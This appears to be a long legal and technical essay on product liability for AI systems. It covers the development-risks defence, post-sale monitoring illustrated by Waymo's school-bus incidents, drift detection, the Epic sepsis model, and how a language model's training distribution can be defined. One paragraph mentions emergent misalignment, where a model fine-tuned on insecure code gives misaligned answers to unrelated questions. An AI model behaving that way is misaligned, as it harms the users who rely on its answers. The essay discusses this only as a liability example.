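Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* traces the defense to thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies there. A 1976 draft directive would have made manufacturers liable even for defects they could not have detected. The European Parliament proposed an exemption for such defects in 1979. Governments disagreed, so the Product Liability Directive of 1985 included the exemption but let each member state drop it. Finland and Luxembourg dropped it entirely, and Spain dropped it for medicines and food.

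To escape liability under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer must prove that knowledge at the time of sale "was not such as to enable the existence of the defect to be discovered". Article 11 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps this defense in similar words, but adds that the state of knowledge must be "objective" and extends the period that counts. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the old ones still cover earlier products.

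Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law. A directive binds governments rather than companies, so if a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't rely on the directive itself against a manufacturer. Judges must still interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as they can.

### Whose knowledge counts?

The United Kingdom worded the defense more generously to producers. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that the British version depends on what a producer of similar products could reasonably have been expected to discover. The European Commission thought this would excuse a company if its competitors were equally unaware of the defect, and took the UK to the European Court of Justice.

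In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), the court held in 1997 that the test is objective and depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went on sale, not on what the manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did. To illustrate accessibility, Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, contrasted an American study in an international English-language journal with a study in a Chinese-language journal that never circulated outside Manchuria. The UK still won the case because the Commission had not shown that British judges would interpret the UK's wording differently from the directive.

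This test is hard for machine-learning developers to meet because researchers in their field publish most of their work online, in English and free of charge. Izquierdo Grau adds that machine translation has made foreign research more accessible. After 2020, when warnings about shortcuts were widespread, a developer who had read none of them could hardly rely on the defense.

A lack of earlier accidents doesn't establish the defense either. In *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), a 12-year-old boy was fastening a sleeping bag to a pushchair when an elastic strap sprang back and its buckle injured his eye. Nobody had reported a similar accident when the company sold the product in 1990. The English Court of Appeal held the company liable for a defective product, although it had not been negligent. The defense failed because a simple test would have revealed the danger without any advance in science.

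Alice would have the same difficulty. The defense fails if someone could have discovered the defect, even if nobody had. The tests with reflective strips came too late for her, but somebody could have run them a year earlier.

### The infected blood case

*A v National Blood Authority* (2001) is the English case most similar to an OOD failure. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried an unidentified form of hepatitis, but scientists did not identify the virus until the late 1980s. For part of the period covered by the claims, no test could detect it in an individual bag of blood.

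The authority argued that the public could expect only reasonable precautions, since the infection was unavoidable. Mr Justice Burton held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, because although doctors knew of the risk, the public had never accepted that some bags would be infected. He called the infected bags "non-standard" products because they differed from what the authority meant to supply, and held that whether the authority could have avoided the infection was irrelevant to whether the bags were defective.

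The authority also relied on the development-risks defense, because it couldn't have discovered the virus in the bags that infected the claimants. Burton held that the defense does not cover a known risk. If a producer knows that some of its products will be dangerous but can't tell which ones, it supplies them at its own risk. The defense could still protect a producer if no one yet knew that such a danger existed.

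Foreseeing the class of failure was enough to defeat the defense, even if the authority couldn't foresee the particular instance. If the same reasoning applies to software, a developer who knows that her detector will miss some unfamiliar pedestrians can't escape liability by showing that she couldn't have identified which ones in advance.

In 1999, however, an Amsterdam court accepted the defense in the case of a patient who had caught HIV from a transfusion. The court found the blood defective but reasoned that the supplier could not in practice have discovered the virus in that donation, because the donor's infection was too recent for the available tests to detect.

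### German courts and the later English criticism

Burton drew support from a 1995 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice about a reusable mineral water bottle that exploded and injured a child. The bottler argued that no available inspection could have found the tiny crack that caused the explosion. The court held that this defense did not cover manufacturing flaws of this kind, because the industry knew that reused bottles could burst.

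In 2009 the same court decided a case closer to software. A driver claimed that his car's side airbags had inflated when he drove through potholes, and that this had caused a stroke. The control system had apparently misclassified the jolts as a collision. The court held that, under the defense, the "defect" is the general risk that comes with the chosen design, not the specific fault that caused the injury. A manufacturer that knew airbags could inflate by mistake therefore couldn't rely on not knowing what would trigger this one. The driver still had to show that the design was defective, which depended partly on whether a safer design had been technically possible.

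English judges have since criticized the blood decision, mainly for how it defined a defect. 2TG's *A Practical Guide to the Consumer Protection Act* (2022) cites two cases about artificial hips, *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), in which the judges rejected Burton's phrase "legitimate expectation". They also held that a court may consider whether the producer could have avoided the risk and how the risk compares with the product's benefits. Mondaq's *Product Liability Laws And Regulations England & Wales 2023* (2023) notes that the UK Supreme Court approved this broader approach in 2022.

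The criticism helps Alice at an earlier stage of the case, where she could argue that every pedestrian detector misses some people, that hers missed fewer than most, and that her cars were therefore not defective. It helps her much less with the development-risks defense, because Burton's ruling that the defense excludes known risks doesn't depend on his definition of a defect.

### Is the defect the tendency to fail or the specific flaw?

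The comparison between blood and software is imperfect. An infected bag differs from the clean ones, while every car in Alice's fleet runs the same detector with the same weights. Only the scene in front of the car varies, and that isn't part of the product. Her case is therefore more like the airbag case, where the danger came from the design. An underspecified model is closer to the blood, because one retrained version may contain a flaw that the others lack. But a stress test can often reveal a bad version, whereas for some time no test could detect the virus.

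The general tendency to fail can itself be a defect. In 2015, the European Court of Justice held that a court could treat a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator as defective, without proof that the particular device was faulty, if it belonged to a group with an abnormally high risk of failure. In *Gee*, the judge took a similar view of artificial hips. The defect is whatever raises the risk of failure so far that the hip is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The possibility of failure alone is not a defect, since all artificial hips can fail.

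A manufacturer may be tempted to describe the same failure in two ways. Alice could describe it broadly, as part of the small error rate of any detector, to deny that the car is defective, and narrowly, as an unknown weakness involving reflective strips, to claim the defense. The injured woman might use the narrow description to argue that a car that drives into people in safety clothing is defective, and the broad one to answer the defense, since everyone knew detectors fail on unfamiliar inputs.

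The new directive refers to "the defectiveness that caused the damage", so a court should use the same description of the defect when deciding whether the product was defective and whether the defect was discoverable. Suppose that of every 1,000 pedestrians at night, comparable detectors miss 50, Alice's misses 30 and Bob's misses 330. If the defect is an abnormally high miss rate, Alice's car is not defective and she needs no defense. Bob's is defective, but a night test would have revealed the defect, so his defense fails. If the defect is the failure to recognize people in reflective strips, both cars may be defective, but a test with a dummy wearing the strips would have revealed the failure, so the defense fails for both developers.

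The objection to this reasoning is that it almost eliminates the defense for software. Once somebody knows which input causes a failure, anyone can reproduce it, so it always seems discoverable in hindsight. A court might therefore ask whether accessible knowledge gave the developer a reason to run the test. That would give Alice a better chance, since reflective strips are meant to help people be seen. But it would also bring back the negligence question of what a reasonable developer would do.

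Emergent misalignment is a better candidate for the defense than darkness or clothing, because a company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024 had no published research on the problem to consult. But a short test would probably have revealed it. If such a model gives misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, asking ten of them has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one misaligned answer, assuming the answers are independent. The company would probably still be liable under the reasoning in *Abouzaid*, but under the blood case it could argue that it was among the first to encounter an unknown danger.

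### What the new directive changes for software

The 1985 directive didn't mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered programs sold on their own. The new directive explicitly includes software, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. A chatbot user who lost only money by following bad investment advice would need another kind of claim.

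The biggest change to the defense is that knowledge gained after the sale can now count against the manufacturer. Suppose Alice sells a car in January 2027 and can update its software over the internet. In 2029, researchers find that detectors like hers miss riders on a new kind of scooter, and in 2030 her car hits one. Under the 1985 rules, only the knowledge available in January 2027 would matter, and the scooter did not exist then. The new defense also covers the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control. The European Union defines control to include the ability to supply updates, even if the manufacturer never supplies any. The 2029 research would therefore count against Alice.

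The wording refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period of control, so a manufacturer could argue that it only has to prove the defect was undiscoverable at one of these times. But Izquierdo Grau quotes an explanation in the 2022 draft that exempts manufacturers only if nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was within their control, which supports the stricter reading.

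A manufacturer can also normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new directive removes that defense if the manufacturer was still in control and the defect was caused by software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The maker of the adaptive elevator in Matthias's example could not escape liability simply by saying that the elevator had learned its behavior after delivery.

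Other changes help claimants with evidence. A person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of the following situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

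The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she has to prove is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. Courts must also consider any failure of a safety product to prevent the damage it is meant to prevent, which matters for automatic emergency braking.

### Should the defense survive?

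Izquierdo Grau doubts that the defense suits AI and would allow it only for medicines and food. He argues that unpredictability is a known feature of AI products, so a manufacturer can't present it as an unknown risk. He also argues that a self-driving car's decisions are more predictable because they are based on data from the whole fleet. Finally, he thinks that a manufacturer who can keep updating a product has no claim to the defense.

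The argument from known unpredictability is the most persuasive and is close to what Burton decided about blood. The argument from fleet data is weaker, because a large dataset can still leave out the situation that causes the crash, and networks trained on the same data can behave differently in new settings. The argument from updates goes further than the final text of the directive. Alice could still use the defense if she proved that nobody could have discovered the problem before the crash.

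Supporters of the defense say it protects innovation. A company can't take precautions against a danger that nobody can discover, so making it pay may not make its products safer. It also can't easily insure against such a danger, and might decide not to sell a useful product. According to Izquierdo Grau, most respondents to the European Commission's consultation opposed removing the defense.

These reasons apply better to a new drug with an unsuspected side effect than to most OOD failures. A developer can often estimate how many failures to expect even if she can't list them. Suppose she sells 100,000 cars and expects ten serious collisions a year from causes she can't identify, costing €1 million each on average. Charging €100 per car per year would cover the cost. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) quotes the usual justification for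 strict liability, that manufacturers are "better placed than individual consumers to absorb and distribute those losses". This is more convincing if the manufacturer can estimate the losses. A small company without data on how often serious failures occur may find the defense more valuable.

Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defense if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also exclude it for new categories of product, such as driverless cars, if the measure is proportionate and serves the public interest. A state that proposes a new exclusion must wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. The same failure could therefore lead to compensation in one country and not in another.

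### The Law Commission's review

The new directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, although Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) notes that Northern Ireland must implement it. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, is reviewing the British rules. Its consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish a final report in late 2027, according to its *Product liability* page. The government doesn't have to follow the Commission's recommendations.

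The consultation paper proposes to keep the development-risks defense. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) reports that the new wording would make clear that courts must judge knowledge objectively, by what was accessible. This would align the text of the British law with the 1997 European decision. A manufacturer that had made or authorized certain modifications, or had failed to supply software updates, also could not argue that a defect arose after the sale.

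Lawyers sometimes call the development-risks defense the "state of the art" defense, but the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) uses that phrase for the separate rule that a product isn't defective just because a later one is safer. Under that rule, Alice's 2024 car would not be defective merely because her 2027 model recognizes reflective strips. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the Commission's review would consider whether this rule needs to change for software that companies can update.

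Two other proposals could matter more to injured people. Mondaq describes seven principles for identifying a defect, any one of which would be enough. For example, a product could be defective if its maker could reasonably have reduced the risk without losing the benefits, if it was materially more dangerous than comparable products, or if ordinary use caused harm beyond what people normally associate with that use. Alice's product might pass the first two tests but be defective under the third, and she would then need the defense.

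The other proposal applies when proof is exceptionally difficult. The manufacturer would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50 percent, or try to disprove it. This could help a pedestrian who can't show why a network failed to recognize her.

### Foreseeable risk in American design cases

US courts usually consider undiscoverability when deciding whether a design is defective, not as a separate defense. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on products liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks, which the claimant normally has to prove. A manufacturing defect requires no such proof, but all of Alice's cars match their intended design, so her victim would usually have to show that the risk was foreseeable and that a better design was feasible.

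American courts have occasionally been stricter. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's highest court held that asbestos companies had a duty to warn of a danger even if nobody could have known of it when they sold their products. Two years later, in a case about an antibiotic that discolored children's teeth, the same court limited that decision to its own facts. It let manufacturers defend themselves by proving that the danger was unknowable, a rule close to the European one.

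American law on infected blood developed differently. In 1970, the Illinois Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue a hospital over hepatitis from a transfusion, even though the hospital said that no test could have detected the virus. The state legislature soon overrode the decision, and nearly every state now has a law that protects blood suppliers from strict liability.

States also differ in how they treat the knowledge available when a product was made. In Florida, the jury in a design case must consider that knowledge, but it doesn't automatically excuse the manufacturer. American claimants can still describe the risk broadly, so Bob would do little better in America than in Europe. The difference matters more to Alice, because an American claimant may fail to prove a foreseeable risk if the evidence doesn't show whether anyone could have discovered the problem with reflective strips.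 In Europe, once the woman had proved a defect, that uncertainty would count against Alice.

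## What must a developer do once failures are reported from the field?

Once Alice learns that her detector missed a woman wearing reflective strips, she has notice, the legal term for information that gives a person reason to know of a danger. A second collision of the same type would be foreseeable even under a narrow description, and a jury would ask what she did between the two.

When one failure is reported, several have usually happened. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so another car in a similar scene may well make the same mistake, and many mistakes go unreported because nobody is hurt. If witnesses or cameras catch one failure in 20, an average of 20 will have happened by the first report.

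### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo robotaxi driving around such a bus (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation based on that one media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week.

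Waymo explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Engineers identified the problem in October, and Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and November 17. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behavior and no collisions.

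The cars kept running in the meantime. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were traveling to and from school. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would suspend service at those times, had a fix, and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district told CBS News that Waymo refused to suspend service (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Waymo decided on December 2 to file a recall, by which time all 3,067 affected cars had the new software.

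The violations continued. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) describes one on December 19, and Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the district had counted 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta violations happened before the August release, that release can't explain all the violations.

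At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for an Austin school bus on January 12. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

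Whether the fix worked therefore depends on how one describes the failure. Waymo's recall dealt with cars that moved off because their software classified them as blocking the bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covered any Waymo that passed a school bus while its stop arm was out, for whatever reason. The November software could have completely fixed the problem in the recall without preventing the January incident. But the broader danger was also known by then, so Waymo had reason to check every step that could send a car past a bus, including the advice of its remote staff.

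### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, the date when Waymo said the fix was fully installed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned blog post that links to the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

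Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. It will answer NHTSA's questions and welcomes discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

The query does not establish that the fix failed. Even if most incidents came after the fix, they may have become less frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If 40 percent of the incidents occurred in those two months and 60 percent in ten later months, the monthly number fell by 70 percent. Waymo's figure also has weaknesses, because a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and pursues it, and few school buses run in summer.

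A lower rate also doesn't settle whether Waymo should have kept its cars away from school buses until it understood the remaining incidents. Waymo has taken similar precautions in other situations. It restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, and it limited freeway driving after problems around construction zones until it could find and address the causes, according to a recall report from NHTSA (2026).

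Waymo's best argument for continuing to operate is that people would otherwise travel with worse drivers. It told CBS News that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year in Austin. Human drivers also meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do, so a fair comparison should use violations per encounter. NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing figure, how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

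### Warnings, recalls and crash reports in the United States

Section 10 of the Restatement on products liability deals with dangers that come to light after a sale. A seller can be liable for failing to warn if a reasonable seller would have done so, which requires all of the following:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk.
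- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Alice easily meets these conditions after the first report because she can send a message to every car's screen. According to the Restatement's commentary, constant monitoring is too burdensome for most products, though courts have long expected it of drug makers. That reasoning is weaker for a connected car that already sends data to its maker. Some states don't accept a post-sale duty, and its scope varies among those that do.

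The section does not fit Waymo well because Waymo owns its robotaxis and has no buyers to warn. As their operator, it owes other road users reasonable care on every trip, no matter when the software was released. Warnings can still help others protect themselves. For example, Atlanta's school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop.

Federal recall law applies to both companies. A manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and must remedy the defect for free. The agency can also order a recall. A standing order also requires makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. When a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

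But passing a school bus without hitting anyone isn't a crash, so the standing order would not have revealed the problem until a car hit somebody. A television station and the cameras on Austin's buses revealed it instead. Once NHTSA knows of a problem, it can demand much more. Its request to Waymo covered three years of complaints, video of each incident, the software version in use and every relevant design change since March 2020. A company that doesn't answer fully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

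### Product monitoring in Europe

German courts have long required manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. A manufacturer must collect and assess complaints, and also follow accident reports and technical research. In a 1986 case about the death of a motorcyclist whose Honda had become unstable because of another company's handlebar fairing, the Federal Court of Justice held that this duty extended to dangers from other companies' accessories. Under this approach, Alice should have read the January 2025 tests with reflective strips, even though none of the three cars was hers.

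Her next duty depends on the danger. In a 2008 case about hazardous nursing beds, the same court held that the manufacturer didn't have to pay for refitting them, because a warning was enough for the owners to deal with the problem. A warning about reflective strips would protect people less well, because it would reach the driver but not the pedestrian. Alice can also probably correct the software at little cost per car.

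Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor each system's performance throughout its lifetime and to plan how they will collect and analyze the data. Under Article 73, they must report a serious incident, such as a death or serious injury, once they establish that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. They usually have up to 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death. They may send an incomplete report first and add details later.

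These articles will have little effect for some time. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as elevators. The two articles mostly don't apply to cars because the EU has separate approval rules for vehicles. Most incidents with medical software are handled by the medical device reporting system.

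### How developers look for drift

If most failures go unreported, a developer needs a way to find them without relying on complaints. One way is to monitor for drift, which is distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. The developer can log the time and place of each input, the software version, the model's answer and confidence, and whether a person overrode the answer. It can also log features of the input, such as an image's brightness or the make of the scanner, and compare recent logs with those from an earlier period.

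One common statistic is the population stability index, which lenders have long used to monitor credit scores. The developer sorts inputs into groups. If pᵢ is a group's share of the earlier data and qᵢ its share of the recent data, the index is

Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

If night images rise from 5 to 30 percent of a detector's inputs and day images fall from 95 to 70 percent, the population stability index is 0.25 × 1.79 + 0.25 × 0.31, or about 0.52. By a common rule of thumb, any value above 0.25 is a major change.

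A second method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as those of image brightness in two periods. With a million images in each period, even a gap of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant, so the developer must also decide how large a gap matters. Neither method measures errors. A detector trained on many night images may stay accurate when more of its inputs are dark, and a concept shift can make a model much less accurate without changing its inputs.

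Developers need ground truth, meaning the correct answers, to measure a model's errors, but it is often missing for the cases the model gets wrong. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a disease. A model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom have it, and doctors test only the patients it flags. Later the mix of patients changes. There are still 100 sick patients, but the model now flags only 50 patients, 20 of whom have the disease. The share of sick patients it finds has fallen from 40 to 20 percent. The hospital can't see this in its records, because 40 percent of alerts were correct in both periods and nobody tested the patients who weren't flagged.

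The hospital could test a random tenth of the patients the model doesn't flag. It would expect to find about 6 sick people among 90 before the change and about 8 among 95 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. It would need a larger sample or several months of data to be sure.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals used a model that repeatedly estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, developed it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

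In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18 percent of all hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. Only 12 percent of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 sepsis cases the model caught.

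Distribution shift may not explain the whole gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, whereas Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria and counted only scores from before onset. Counting later scores can make a model look accurate because it recognizes sepsis that doctors are already treating. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80.

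Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as hospitals do before using it. But in October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and began recommending that each hospital train it on its own data before use. After the 2021 study, Epic and its customers had notice that the original version might perform much worse than advertised. A hospital that kept using it without testing it locally would have had trouble calling missed cases unforeseeable.

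Sometimes a simple count of alerts gives an earlier warning. In another study, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43 percent early in the COVID-19 pandemic, although the number of patients fell by 35 percent. The rise showed that the model was working in conditions nobody had tested, but the count alone couldn't show that the alerts were wrong, because some of the extra patients flagged were certainly very ill. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

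### When an update causes the next failure

Changing one part of a system can cause failures in another. According to Waymo, the feature that sent its cars past school buses had been in the software all along and caused trouble only after engineers changed a different part. Testing only the changed part might have missed the problem. After each change, a careful developer reruns its full set of test scenarios, including past failures, and installs the new version on a few cars first. Waymo released the November fix in stages.

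Rare failures take longer to rule out. By the rule of three, a company needs 30,000 school bus encounters without a violation to show that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. Waymo reports thousands of encounters a week. At 3,000 a week, reaching 30,000 would take ten weeks. A new release during that time would restart the count unless the company could show that the change didn't affect how its cars drive around school buses.

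An update can also destroy evidence. Article 73 of the AI Act therefore requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that might affect a later inquiry into the causes. A developer facing a dangerous fault can keep a copy of the old version and its logs, report the incident, and then install the fix.

### Does updating create a wider duty?

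A company that starts fixing products after sale may take on obligations it could otherwise have avoided. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is generally not liable for failing to recall a product unless a government order requires a recall. But a seller that chooses to recall a product must do so with reasonable care. In *Bell Helicopter v. Bradshaw* (1979), a Texas court reasoned similarly that a manufacturer that had undertaken to replace an unsafe rotor blade had to use reasonable means to finish the job.

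The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2014) goes further in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, arguing that courts may expect more of companies as those companies learn more about how people use their products and gain more control over them. Alice can see where her cars are, how often they brake and which software they run. That makes more accidents foreseeable to her than to a carmaker of the 1980s, and gives her a cheaper way to prevent them.

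The objection is that this rewards ignorance, since a company might collect less data or stop sending updates to reduce its liability. European law limits the benefit of stopping updates, because a manufacturer that could supply them still counts as in control of the product. In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives some reassurance to companies that make repairs. It bars an injured person from using a repair made after her accident to prove negligence or a defect, but it doesn't stop people injured after the repair from using it as evidence. If a Waymo had hit a child beside a school bus in January 2026, the child's lawyers could have used the November fix to show that the company already knew of the danger.

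## Can the training distribution of a language model or agent be defined at all?

Developers monitor a pedestrian detector for drift by comparing recent street images with older ones. The maker of a chatbot has no comparable baseline, because the model was trained on much of the web and users ask about almost anything. After a harmful answer, the maker can still claim that the question was out of distribution, but nobody can check that claim without first defining the distribution.

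The training distribution is easy to define for a network that reads handwritten digits, because every training image is on file and shows one of ten digits. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) gives the strict definition for such networks, under which an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes in the training data, as with the letter K. A 7 with a bar through it is a harder case, but the developer can search the training images for barred sevens.

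A language model has no such list of classes, and its training has several stages. It first learns to predict the next word in web pages, books and computer code. People then compare its answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they prefer. The developer also uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving problems. At that stage the model learns from its own attempts, so the training data change as the model changes.

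The stages also differ greatly in size. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Only 1.6 billion of them, about 1 in 2,900, come from the stages after next-word prediction, which prepare the model to answer users.

A very low probability given the training data doesn't make an input OOD, because almost every ordinary question has a very low probability too. If each word of a 40-word question has, on average, a 1 in 50 chance of following the words before it, the probability of the whole question is 50⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁸.

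Researchers who need a clear boundary between data inside and outside the training distribution sometimes train a small model of their own. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained from scratch on simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. These stories should contain no typing errors, so any story with one is outside the training distribution, which nobody could say about a model trained on the web.

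The training distribution of a general-purpose model can be defined in at least four ways: by the text itself, the kind of task, the combination of familiar parts, or the pattern of use. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much syrup to give a child who weighs 31 pounds (14.06 kg). The label allows 15 mg of medicine per kilogram, and the syrup contains 24 mg per milliliter. The correct dose is therefore 211 mg, or about 8.8 ml, but the chatbot answers 10 ml. Whether the question was out of distribution can depend on which definition is used.

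### The text itself

The parent's exact question almost certainly never appeared in the training data, but "mg per kilogram" must have appeared many times. Whether the question counts as part of the training data therefore depends on how long a passage has to match.

Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, a tool that looks for such matches in a model's answers. It sorts the training text in advance so it can find any phrase quickly. It then finds the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows up to ten source documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens. When an OLMo model solved a problem from a mathematics competition, the tool found one step of the calculation, with the same numbers, in the training data.

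A match could be useful evidence after an accident. If the sentence with the wrong dose appears in the training data, the company can hardly claim that the advice was new to its model. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. A missing match is even weaker evidence, because the data may contain a paraphrase that the search misses. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, where OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens.

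Only someone with the full training data can run such a search, so an injured person usually can't.

### The kind of task

Under a second approach, an input is in distribution if the model was trained on that sort of task, however the input is worded. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes shift for language models in roughly this way, as a change of language, subject area or task.

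*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiments. The researchers reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks that are common there than on rarer versions that are no harder. One task was to decode a message by shifting every letter back through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

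Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

Accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words. Two prompts of the same kind can therefore differ in difficulty only because of their answers, which makes it harder to sort prompts into familiar and unfamiliar. If the same tendency affected the syrup question, it would favor a round 10 ml over 8.8.

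These results are now dated. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, but the difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having it sort words that all began with the same letter. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 to 92 percent, depending on how likely the answer was.

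Models of 2026 show a similar gap on much stranger tasks. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked five models to solve them in languages that hardly anyone uses. In Befunge-98, the program runs in several directions across a grid, and in Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The researchers couldn't see the companies' training data, so they used public code collections as a proxy. GitHub, a code-sharing website, had 684,596 projects labeled as Python, 86 as Befunge-98 and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays.

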